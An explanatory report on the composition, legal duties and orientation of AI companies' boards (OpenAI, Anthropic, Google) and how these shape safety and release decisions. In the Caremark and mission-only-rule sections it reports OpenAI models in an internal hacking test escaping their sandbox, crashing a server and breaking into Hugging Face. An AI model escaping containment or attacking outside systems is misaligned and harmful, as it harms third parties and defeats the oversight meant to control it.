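# How the Boards of AI Companies Are Composed and Oriented, and How This Affects Safety Decisions

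## What a board does in an AI company, and what its orientation means

A board of directors legally governs a company, sets its strategy, and hires and can dismiss its chief executive. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini), the board can in principle also stop the release of a system it thinks is too dangerous. People disagree about what directors should care about most. Some want a board that focuses on profit, legal risk, and the company's standing with governments and customers. Others want directors who put ethics and social impact first, and some of them also want directors with varied backgrounds and outlooks. The choice could affect whether a company delays a release, how much it spends on safety and whom it trusts to run it. It could also matter less than either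 side hopes, because most decisions about AI systems never reach the board.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders own the company, elect its directors and expect a return on their money. The directors choose the chief executive, approve large commitments and oversee the company's risks, usually while holding another job elsewhere. The chief executive and other executives run the company from day to day. They know far more about it than the directors, who depend on them for most of their information. These roles overlap, since a chief executive often sits on the board and founders often own a lot of stock. Partly for that reason, companies also appoint independent directors, who are not employees or managers and have no ties that would compromise their judgment. Because independence refers only to such ties, an independent director may still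 care about nothing except the share price.

Every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty and care, to the organisation they serve. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that what loyalty requires depends on the kind of organisation. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe loyalty to its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to private owners, so its directors owe loyalty to its charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

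AI companies have combined these forms in unusual ways. OpenAI's business is a PBC, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. Anthropic is also a PBC, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board. Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary publicly traded corporation.

### How a release decision travels upward

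When a company wants to sell access to a newly trained model, the steps it follows come mostly from its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these steps unusually clearly, and OpenAI was still referring readers to it in May 2026.

The testing team first runs automated tests of whether the model can help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and can ask for deeper investigation, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and then recommends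 release, more testing or stronger protection.

The chief executive or a designee makes the release decision and may accept any remaining risk. The advisory group cannot delay the decision, because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can observe the process and call for reports, and the board may reverse a decision. But the process does not require directors to vote before a model is released. The release goes ahead unless directors intervene, which they can do only if they learn of a problem in time. Directors sometimes review safety information before a release. OpenAI has reported that the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, its 2024 reasoning model.

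Anthropic's process has different steps but a similar result. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Trust hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose much of the risk. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust also gained regular briefings and a say over outside reviewers in April 2026.

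Google has published less about its highest level of decision-making. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Some Alphabet directors sit with senior managers on a separate council about artificial general intelligence, which offers perspectives and recommendations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers governance in one paragraph and does not mention a role for the board.

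So at all three companies, executives or a forum below the board make the ordinary release decisions, partly for practical reasons. OpenAI cites the faster pace of its releases as a reason for relying on automated tests, and a part-time board could hardly study every model at that pace. Directors do choose the chief executive and, if they insist, can decide what the safety framework requires and which reports they receive. A board's priorities probably affect releases mostly indirectly, through a chief executive who knows what the board would refuse.

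### Two orientations

A board's orientation is the set of considerations it puts first when they conflict with others. A commercially oriented board puts profit, legal exposure and legitimacy first. Legitimacy here means that regulators, customers, investors and the public accept the company as a proper holder of its power. A mission-oriented board puts ethics, social impact and, in some versions, diversity of viewpoint first. These are ideal types, deliberately simplified for comparison with real boards, and every real board is a mixture of the two.

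| | Commercially oriented board | Mission-oriented board |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a reason | Revenue, market position, liability, reputation | Harm or benefit to people, including those who never buy anything from the company |
| Answers to | Shareholders and, in practice, regulators and big customers | A stated purpose, and whoever has the power to enforce it |
| Fears | Losing capital or customers to a rival; a ruinous lawsuit or a ban | Helping to cause serious harm; sliding into ordinary profit-seeking |
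| Recruits | Executives, investors, lawyers, former officials | Safety researchers, ethicists, heads of public-interest organisations |

The difference between a commercially oriented board and a mission-oriented one shows only when commercial interests and the mission conflict. For example, a model may have passed every test the law requires, with a rival launching next week and the safety group holding a concern it cannot yet quantify. A commercially oriented board would ask what the company could lose if the concern proved right, and weigh that against the cost of waiting. A mission-oriented board would ask how bad the harm could be and who would suffer it. Both might well delay the release, but they would disagree if the harm were grave but unlikely ever to affect the company, or if it fell on people without the means to sue.

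### Three concerns under the name of ethics

"Ethics" in the second column covers at least three concerns, and a board can have any one without the others. The first is preventing catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. The second is fairness to the groups a system affects, such as job applicants whom a hiring tool scores lower because of their race. The third is diversity among the directors in expertise, sex, ethnicity, politics or life experience.

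The release path above is mainly meant to address catastrophic risks. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" that its framework covers as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It handles lesser harms elsewhere in the company and says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get the attention they require. Racial bias alone would not put a model over any threshold in the procedure, however unjust the results, so a director could take the framework seriously and never hear about discrimination.

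Different people inside companies also care about different concerns. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies about what had led their employers to take fairness and related problems seriously. One practitioner said that colleagues who cared deeply about AI safety could be persuaded to care about fairness only when it was presented as a matter of safety and long-term benefit, and that arguments about compliance did not persuade them.

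A board's variety is also separate from its orientation. A board can put revenue first or worry about human extinction whether its members come from many countries and professions or are a handful of like-minded philosophers. The usual argument for variety is that people with different experience notice different dangers. OpenAI applies a version of this argument to its Safety Advisory Group, which is supposed to bring a diversity of perspectives to the evidence on catastrophic risk. The group's variety is meant to help prevent catastrophe, and the company's leadership still chooses its members.

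### Why a commercial board may be cautious

Commercial motives can also favour safety. All the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed named fear of bad press as a major motive for responsible conduct, and nearly all named legal compliance. Some companies worried even about lawsuits with little merit, because a court case can make embarrassing internal documents public. The interviews took place in 2023, mostly with engineers and scientists in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment, so they are evidence about companies in general and only indirectly about the boards of AI developers. Still, any director would recognise the fear of bad press.

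The law can also widen the range of risks an AI company looks for. OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, which is a far lower bar than OpenAI had set for itself. The document also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed the related category of persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. It is less clear how much this changes in practice, because several capability tiers in the legal document repeat the older thresholds almost word for word, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

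This kind of caution, though, applies to harms that appear soon, can be traced to the company, and will attract lawsuits or press coverage. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* contrasts biased outputs, which people tend to discover fairly quickly, with hazards that may surface only years later. On that reasoning, a commercially oriented board might do more about discrimination than a mission-oriented board focused on catastrophe, but less about an unprecedented danger.

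Fear of exposure can also keep companies quiet. One practitioner in the study by Wang and colleagues worked for a company that hid its fairness work because any public claim would invite criticism. Another said legal uncertainty made companies wonder whether examining their own systems would create new risk. Several said their employers put more into fairness work when the market was good.

A board's commitment to its company's mission can favor release as well as delay. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) warn in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that nonprofits could be too cautious and hold back large benefits. A sincere board can also persuade itself to move quickly. When Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing the risks that rival systems already pose, its policy calls for it to explain the benefits of advancing the frontier, including benefits to its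 mission. A director who believes that a careful company must stay among the leaders to have any influence has a mission-based reason to release.

### Reading a board's orientation from outside

Nobody can observe a board's orientation directly. Outsiders infer it from the board's legal mandate, who appoints the directors, who the directors are, and what the board has done.

The mandate is the easiest to look up and perhaps the least informative. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a benefit corporation, of which the PBC is one type, can use the public as a pretext while it pursues profit, because little in its legal form would stop it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports scholars' complaint that the PBC is nearly redundant, since courts already give the directors of ordinary corporations wide room to consider people other than shareholders. If both points are right, a board could act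 much the same under either kind of charter.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein rightly put more weight on the power to choose directors, because the power to remove directors gives someone leverage over them that a statement of purpose does not. But insulating a board from shareholders also carries a risk. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors, so if such a board misunderstands its mission or serves its own interests, there may be nobody who can correct it. People who don't appoint directors can also put pressure on them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold a share in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's board came under pressure from such people when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and it took him back within days.

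Directors' careers are public, but they are only a rough guide to how directors vote. The same chapter plausibly connects OpenAI's commercial turn with the replacement of safety-focused directors by figures from government and the technology industry. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's nonprofit board when the chapter appeared, also had his own company, Sierra, which sells AI products to businesses. That background suggests a commercial orientation, but Taylor contrasted Sierra's aim of making a product for enterprises with OpenAI's aim of building artificial general intelligence, and described his job on OpenAI's board as governance. Such remarks are easy to make, so how he voted when the two aims conflicted would be better evidence of his orientation.

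A board's past decisions would be the best evidence of its orientation if more of them were public and informative. A decision reveals orientation to an outsider only when profit and mission conflicted, and companies seldom publish the arguments in those cases. A delay might reflect conscience, fear of a lawsuit or a product that was not ready. A board that has never overruled its chief executive may be timid, or it may have chosen someone who does not bring it plans it would reject. Where executives decide first and tell the directors afterwards, as they normally do at Anthropic, a board that agrees with them leaves almost no public evidence that it considered the question.

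## What the law requires directors to weigh

The law limits which considerations a director may act on, and the limits differ among Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic and the two boards at OpenAI. Most of these rules come from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Delaware's courts ask whom the directors were serving, whether they informed themselves and whether they acted in good faith, but rarely tell them what to decide.

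### The ordinary corporation

Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, enforced the ordinary director's duty to shareholders in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The directors of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that charged for few of its listings, had adopted a takeover defence to protect the site's culture of public service. eBay, a minority shareholder, sued. The court struck down the defence and held that directors of a for-profit company may not follow a policy that openly aims at something other than value for its shareholders.

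Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court leaves the decision alone. If a board held back a model for six months on the ground that a serious accident would drive customers away, a court would be unlikely to ask whether the directors privately cared more about the victims. Delaware also lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. An ordinary board can therefore be very cautious if it wants to be, but shareholders can hardly force it to be.

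However, a board may not break the law for profit. Delaware courts treat a director who knowingly approves illegal conduct as disloyal, even if the company would earn more from the conduct than it would pay in fines.

### The duty to watch for critical risks

Directors can also breach their duty by failing to monitor the company. The leading case, *In re Caremark* (1996), concerned a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. The court reasoned that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning of serious problems, especially legal violations. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Both count as bad faith, so the charter clause on carelessness doesn't protect them. The judge in *Caremark* warned that such claims would be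 among the hardest in corporate law to win, and for two decades shareholders nearly always lost.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these claims more credible. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it, and managers did not pass on the alarming test results they received. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

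The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months and killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had no committee on aircraft safety and no regular channel for hearing employees' safety concerns, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The court regarded that crash as a warning that the directors had ignored. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

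That money went to Boeing, because in an oversight case a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, for the company's losses. The families of the dead have to bring their own claims. The duty also concerns procedure much more than outcome. A board that receives full reports on a dangerous model, discusses them and lawfully releases the model anyway has probably met its *Caremark* duty.

Delaware's courts have not settled what is mission critical for an AI developer, though the danger from its own models is an obvious candidate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it as one of the first publicly known cases of its kind. OpenAI's directors now have a warning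 comparable to Boeing's first crash, and they would find it harder to defend themselves after a second escape. But judges have been more willing to fault boards for overlooking violations of law than for taking business risks, and no specific law yet covers many of the dangers from AI.

### Balancing in a public benefit corporation

Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight a PBC's directors must give to shareholders, to the people the company affects, or to the public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet the balancing requirement if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict do not act in bad faith merely by failing to balance these interests, so they will rarely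 pay damages for it.

This duty applies to Anthropic's board and, outside safety and security, to the board of OpenAI's PBC. It would probably have protected Craigslist's directors. It would also protect a board that gave the public benefit very little weight, as long as the directors had considered it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff who opposed the company's original restructuring plan. That values the company at about $500 billion and a 2% holding at about $10 billion. A stock market listing would therefore let far more people sue,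 but all of them would be investors. An investor who loses money because of a delay has a more obvious reason to sue than one who thinks the company is endangering strangers.

The strangers have no claim under the balancing duty, though they can bring ordinary lawsuits, such as negligence suits, once they have been harmed. The Foundation is an unusual shareholder because it holds enough stock to sue and has a charitable reason to do so, although replacing the directors would be simpler than suing.

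### The nonprofit director's duty

The Foundation's own directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, sets out the directors' duties.

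Humanity cannot go to court to enforce OpenAI's mission, so a public official acts on its behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Not For Private Gain interprets the arrangement as allowing the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Unlike a shareholder, an attorney general gains nothing from a higher share price. But the office has many other cases, and to intervene it has to find out what the directors did.

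The Foundation pays for its charitable work out of its stake in the company, so even a nonprofit director can sincerely believe that faster growth serves the mission. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

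Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they have a different duty. The California Attorney General therefore required them to take annual training on both sets of duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training. It can remind directors which role they are acting in, but they still have to set aside in one meeting what they weighed in the other.

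### OpenAI's mission-only rule

Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the charter of OpenAI's PBC must require its directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Under this mission-only rule, the directors do not have to balance interests on these issues, and their loyalty is much the same as that of the Foundation's directors.

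The memorandum ties the rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages the company except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. OpenAI's charter uses this exception to restrict what directors may consider. The rule appears in the charter's article on public benefit, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval, so neither investors nor executives can remove the rule on their own.

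A shareholder might still challenge the rule, since the PBC statute requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with the others and a charter normally cannot contradict a statute. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) permits this kind of restriction and that its investors accepted the charter. Delaware's attorney general made the rule a condition of not opposing the restructuring, which suggests her office thought it valid, but only a court could settle the question.

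A more immediate problem is that the memorandum does not define "safety and security". The phrase includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, as well as the company board's own decisions on such matters. It clearly covers releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers the budget for safety research, a military contract or lobbying against a safety law. In 2025, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. Not For Private Gain (2026) later asked OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's rights and to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

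The rule would cover much of what OpenAI does if read broadly, because the speed of research, the choice of customers and spending on testing all affect risk. A narrow reading would limit it to matters that somebody has already labelled as safety issues. Whoever prepares the board's agenda may therefore determine which duty applies before the directors discuss anything.

The same report rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, largely because of the Hugging Face incident. On July 4, 2026, AI agents crashed an internal server at OpenAI. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. Resuming the tests may well have been reckless, but it is weak evidence that directors broke the mission-only rule. Employees seem to have made the decision, and nothing public shows that anyone consulted the board. Even directors who considered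 only the mission could have misjudged the danger.

Proving a violation would be difficult in any case. A director who worries about losing revenue can argue that staying ahead of rivals serves the mission, and may believe it. The rule would be easiest to enforce against a board that recorded a plainly financial reason in its minutes, which well-advised directors seldom do.

### An invented example

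A hypothetical example shows when a director's legal duty would change a decision. Suppose a company can release a model now or spend three months improving its safeguards. Waiting would cost the company $200 million and cut the chance of a disaster causing $50 billion in harm from 2% to 1%. The expected saving to society is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million.

Suppose also that the company would have to pay for only 10% of the harm, or $5 billion. Waiting would then save it an expected $50 million. A profit-only board releases the model, because waiting costs $200 million. A mission-only board delays, because waiting prevents $500 million in expected harm. Both boards would delay if the company had to pay for more than 40% of the harm, since 40% of $500 million is $200 million. At 10%, the profit-only board would refuse to wait even if the new safeguards removed the danger completely, because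 avoiding a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss is worth only $100 million to it.

The general rule is short. Let *C* be the cost of delay, *d* the reduction in the probability of disaster, *H* the total harm and *s* the share of it that the company pays for. Let *R* be the reputational loss, meaning the customers, staff and political goodwill that the company would lose on top of any compensation. A profit-only board delays if:

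*d* × (*s* × *H* + *R*) > *C*

A mission-only board delays if:

*d* × *H* > *C*

In the example, *C* divided by *d* is $20 billion, so the profit-only board will wait only if a disaster would cost the company more than that in liability and reputation together. With $5 billion of liability, the reputational loss would have to exceed $15 billion. A loss that large is conceivable for a company whose customers could easily move to a competitor, and the risk of it is the main reason to expect caution from a commercially oriented board.

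In the inequality for the mission-only board, the company's $200 million stands for what everyone loses by waiting, but the two amounts would often differ. When customers switch to a rival's product, the company loses revenue but the customers may lose very little. Patients waiting for a medical advance could lose much more than the company does. If a delay cost the company $30 million and the public $700 million in lost benefits, the profit-only board would delay and the mission-only board would release. OpenAI's rule would require its directors to ignore the loss to shareholders and consider only how the delay would harm the mission.

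Nobody knows *d* with much precision, either. The mission-only board in the original example should release the model if waiting cuts the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points, a difference far too small for safety tests to measure. Two boards with the same orientation could easily disagree about *d*.

Stricter liability would make a profit-only board act more like a mission-only one, but only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster did $10 trillion of harm, a company worth $500 billion could pay for at most 5% of it. The case for requiring directors to consider the mission is therefore strongest for the largest disasters.

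### How lawsuits raise the cost of harm

In 2026 American states tried to make OpenAI pay for more of the harm they attribute to it, and Florida was the first to sue, in June. Gold reported in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* that the state accused the company of negligence, deceptive practices and product liability violations. Florida also asked the court to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant. Delaware's protections for directors limit claims by shareholders and the company, but they do not stop a state from suing a director over his own conduct.

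Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a wider investigation and said that OpenAI claimed to be cooperating. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reported that New York and California led the investigation and that New York had subpoenaed the company's internal policies on its models. California's attorney general, whose office supervises OpenAI's parent nonprofit, was therefore also investigating the company.

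The Hugging Face incident brought in more states. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a coalition of 15. The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama also opened its own investigation under its consumer protection laws.

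On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and self-harm and gave dangerous medical advice. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that they want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want the court to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children, including parental controls, and would work with the states on policy. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the allegations may predate a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, though the states doubt that this version is any safer.

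These are still allegations, but the possible cost is large. Fortune reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users of its social networks. That is close to the $20 billion at which the profit-only board in the example would choose to wait. The demands about self-improving models and risky tests could also impose costs before any disaster happens, which would give a commercially oriented board a reason to care about dangers it might otherwise put off.

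### How penalties can reward narrower promises

In the October suits, the states argue under consumer protection law that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. That accusation would be harder to make against a company that had said less about its testing. Legal risk can therefore make a board cautious about what the company promises as well as what it releases.

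California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, creates a similar incentive. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law lists topics the framework must address, such as danger thresholds and the use of outside evaluators, but mostly leaves the substance to the company. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

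Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The legislature had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Either figure is small compared with a $200 million delay. Directors have a stronger reason to take the law seriously, because SB 53 makes the company's framework legally binding. A director who knowingly approved a release that breached the framework would be approving illegal conduct, which Delaware's courts treat as disloyalty. Directors therefore have reason to follow the framework and to prefer one that is easy to follow.

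Critics noticed the incentive early. A LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the argument that companies would be safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers write the standards others judge them by.

OpenAI soon faced an accusation of this kind. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not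 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Three months later OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. (One of the report's signatories, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, had also criticised OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex.) The two texts largely support the charge where procedures are concerned:

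| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | Further development stops | No deployment while the risk is unacceptable; no explicit duty to stop development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards | Its recommendations inform the decision |
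| Models used inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |

In other respects, OpenAI promises more in the newer document, which covers harmful manipulation and sets a lower threshold for how large a disaster must be to count. Those additions follow the definitions in California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's binding promises became wider where regulators had specified the content and weaker where regulators had left it to the company, as one would expect if legal exposure discourages voluntary commitments.

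OpenAI (2026) explains the new framework differently, describing it as a public document about specific legal obligations. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. By this account, the new framework has not replaced the stronger promises. The company also had an administrative reason to write one document that would satisfy two governments. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) had asked California to accept compliance with the European code as compliance with the state's own rules. The timing of the new framework is consistent with a wish to escape the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but also with this explanation.

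The older promises still have some force. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that OpenAI paused some of its training and testing when Astra, then an unreleased model, approached the critical level for hacking ability. A misleading statement about the Preparedness Framework could also violate SB 53's ban on false statements or a state's consumer protection law. However, OpenAI has designated the text with the weaker procedures as the published framework it now has a duty to comply with.

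The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, a kind of use that the new framework covers only in part. KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53, because the reporting duty is mostly limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law exempts this kind of safety evaluation.

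## Who appoints and removes the directors

Courts give directors so much discretion that two boards with the same legal duty can run a company quite differently. The choice of directors therefore tends to matter more than the purpose written into a company's charter. Enforcing that purpose requires a lawsuit that is hard to win. Someone with the power to remove directors only has to vote, often without giving a reason, and the directors know this when they make decisions.

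The power to appoint and remove directors has limits. Directors owe their loyalty to the organisation they serve and may act against the wishes of whoever appointed them. Someone who can replace only three of seven directors cannot force a decision, and someone who learns of a problem only after the event cannot use the power in time.

### Votes without ownership

In the simplest kind of corporation every share carries one vote, so whoever owns more than half the shares can elect the whole board. But a company's charter can create several classes of stock whose voting power isn't proportional to the money invested. Founders often use this to raise capital without giving up control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure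 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also use special classes to give board seats to bodies that are supposed to protect a mission.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake in the company and a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to elect the company's directors. It can also remove all of them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. If the Foundation held only ordinary shares, the other shareholders could outvote it for every seat. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake than the Foundation when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but it cannot elect any directors.

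The Foundation has no shareholders, so its existing directors choose new directors. At the restructuring, all the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. Most of them would therefore have had to remove themselves from that board to replace the company's directors.

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general addressed part of this problem by giving the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

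A second nonprofit-only director could change the result of a close vote. Suppose seven people sit on both boards, two sit only on the Foundation's, and the company's directors favour a risky release by 4 votes to 3. The seven shared directors would have little reason to change their votes when the Foundation's board meets, because the two boards have nearly the same legal duty on safety questions. If both nonprofit-only directors object, the Foundation opposes the release by 5 votes to 4. With only one nonprofit-only director, the vote would be a 4–4 tie. But if the company's directors had favoured the release by 5 to 2, the Foundation's board would also have favoured it, by 5 to 4, even with both nonprofit-only directors objecting.

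Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. She also worried that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation has very strong legal power to appoint and remove directors, but in practice the people who would use it have already taken part in the decisions they would be correcting. Its safety committee can act more directly by halting a release without replacing any directors.

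### How Anthropic built its trust

Anthropic gave a separate group of outsiders the power to choose many of its directors. Its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors make a profit. For the same reason, it became a public benefit corporation.

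When Anthropic closed a large investment round in 2023, it issued a special class of stock, Class T, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and created a board seat for the new investors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would gain the right to elect more directors as the company aged and raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

By February 2026, ahead of that schedule, the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors. Anthropic announced in April that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed the whole board in early October. One of the trust's four seats had become vacant by then, and Narasimhan and two other business executives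 held the other three. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist.

The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time. A single vacancy had ended the majority held by the trust's appointees.

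Earlier versions of the charter also limited the trust by requiring either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, which were listed in a secret agreement. Three directors on a board of five make up only 60%, so they could not have approved those matters without the investors' director. By October 2026, loops found no such rule in the charter, though an unpublished agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

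Two of the first five trustees left early, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Jason Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with his work at RAND, a research organisation. Christiano, who later joined OpenAI's Foundation, resigned in April 2024 to take a government job. Of the other three, only Neil Buddy Shah, now the chair, was still a trustee in October 2026. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined that month, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, but one of the five places remained empty.

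### Anthropic's seven seats after the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, described five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
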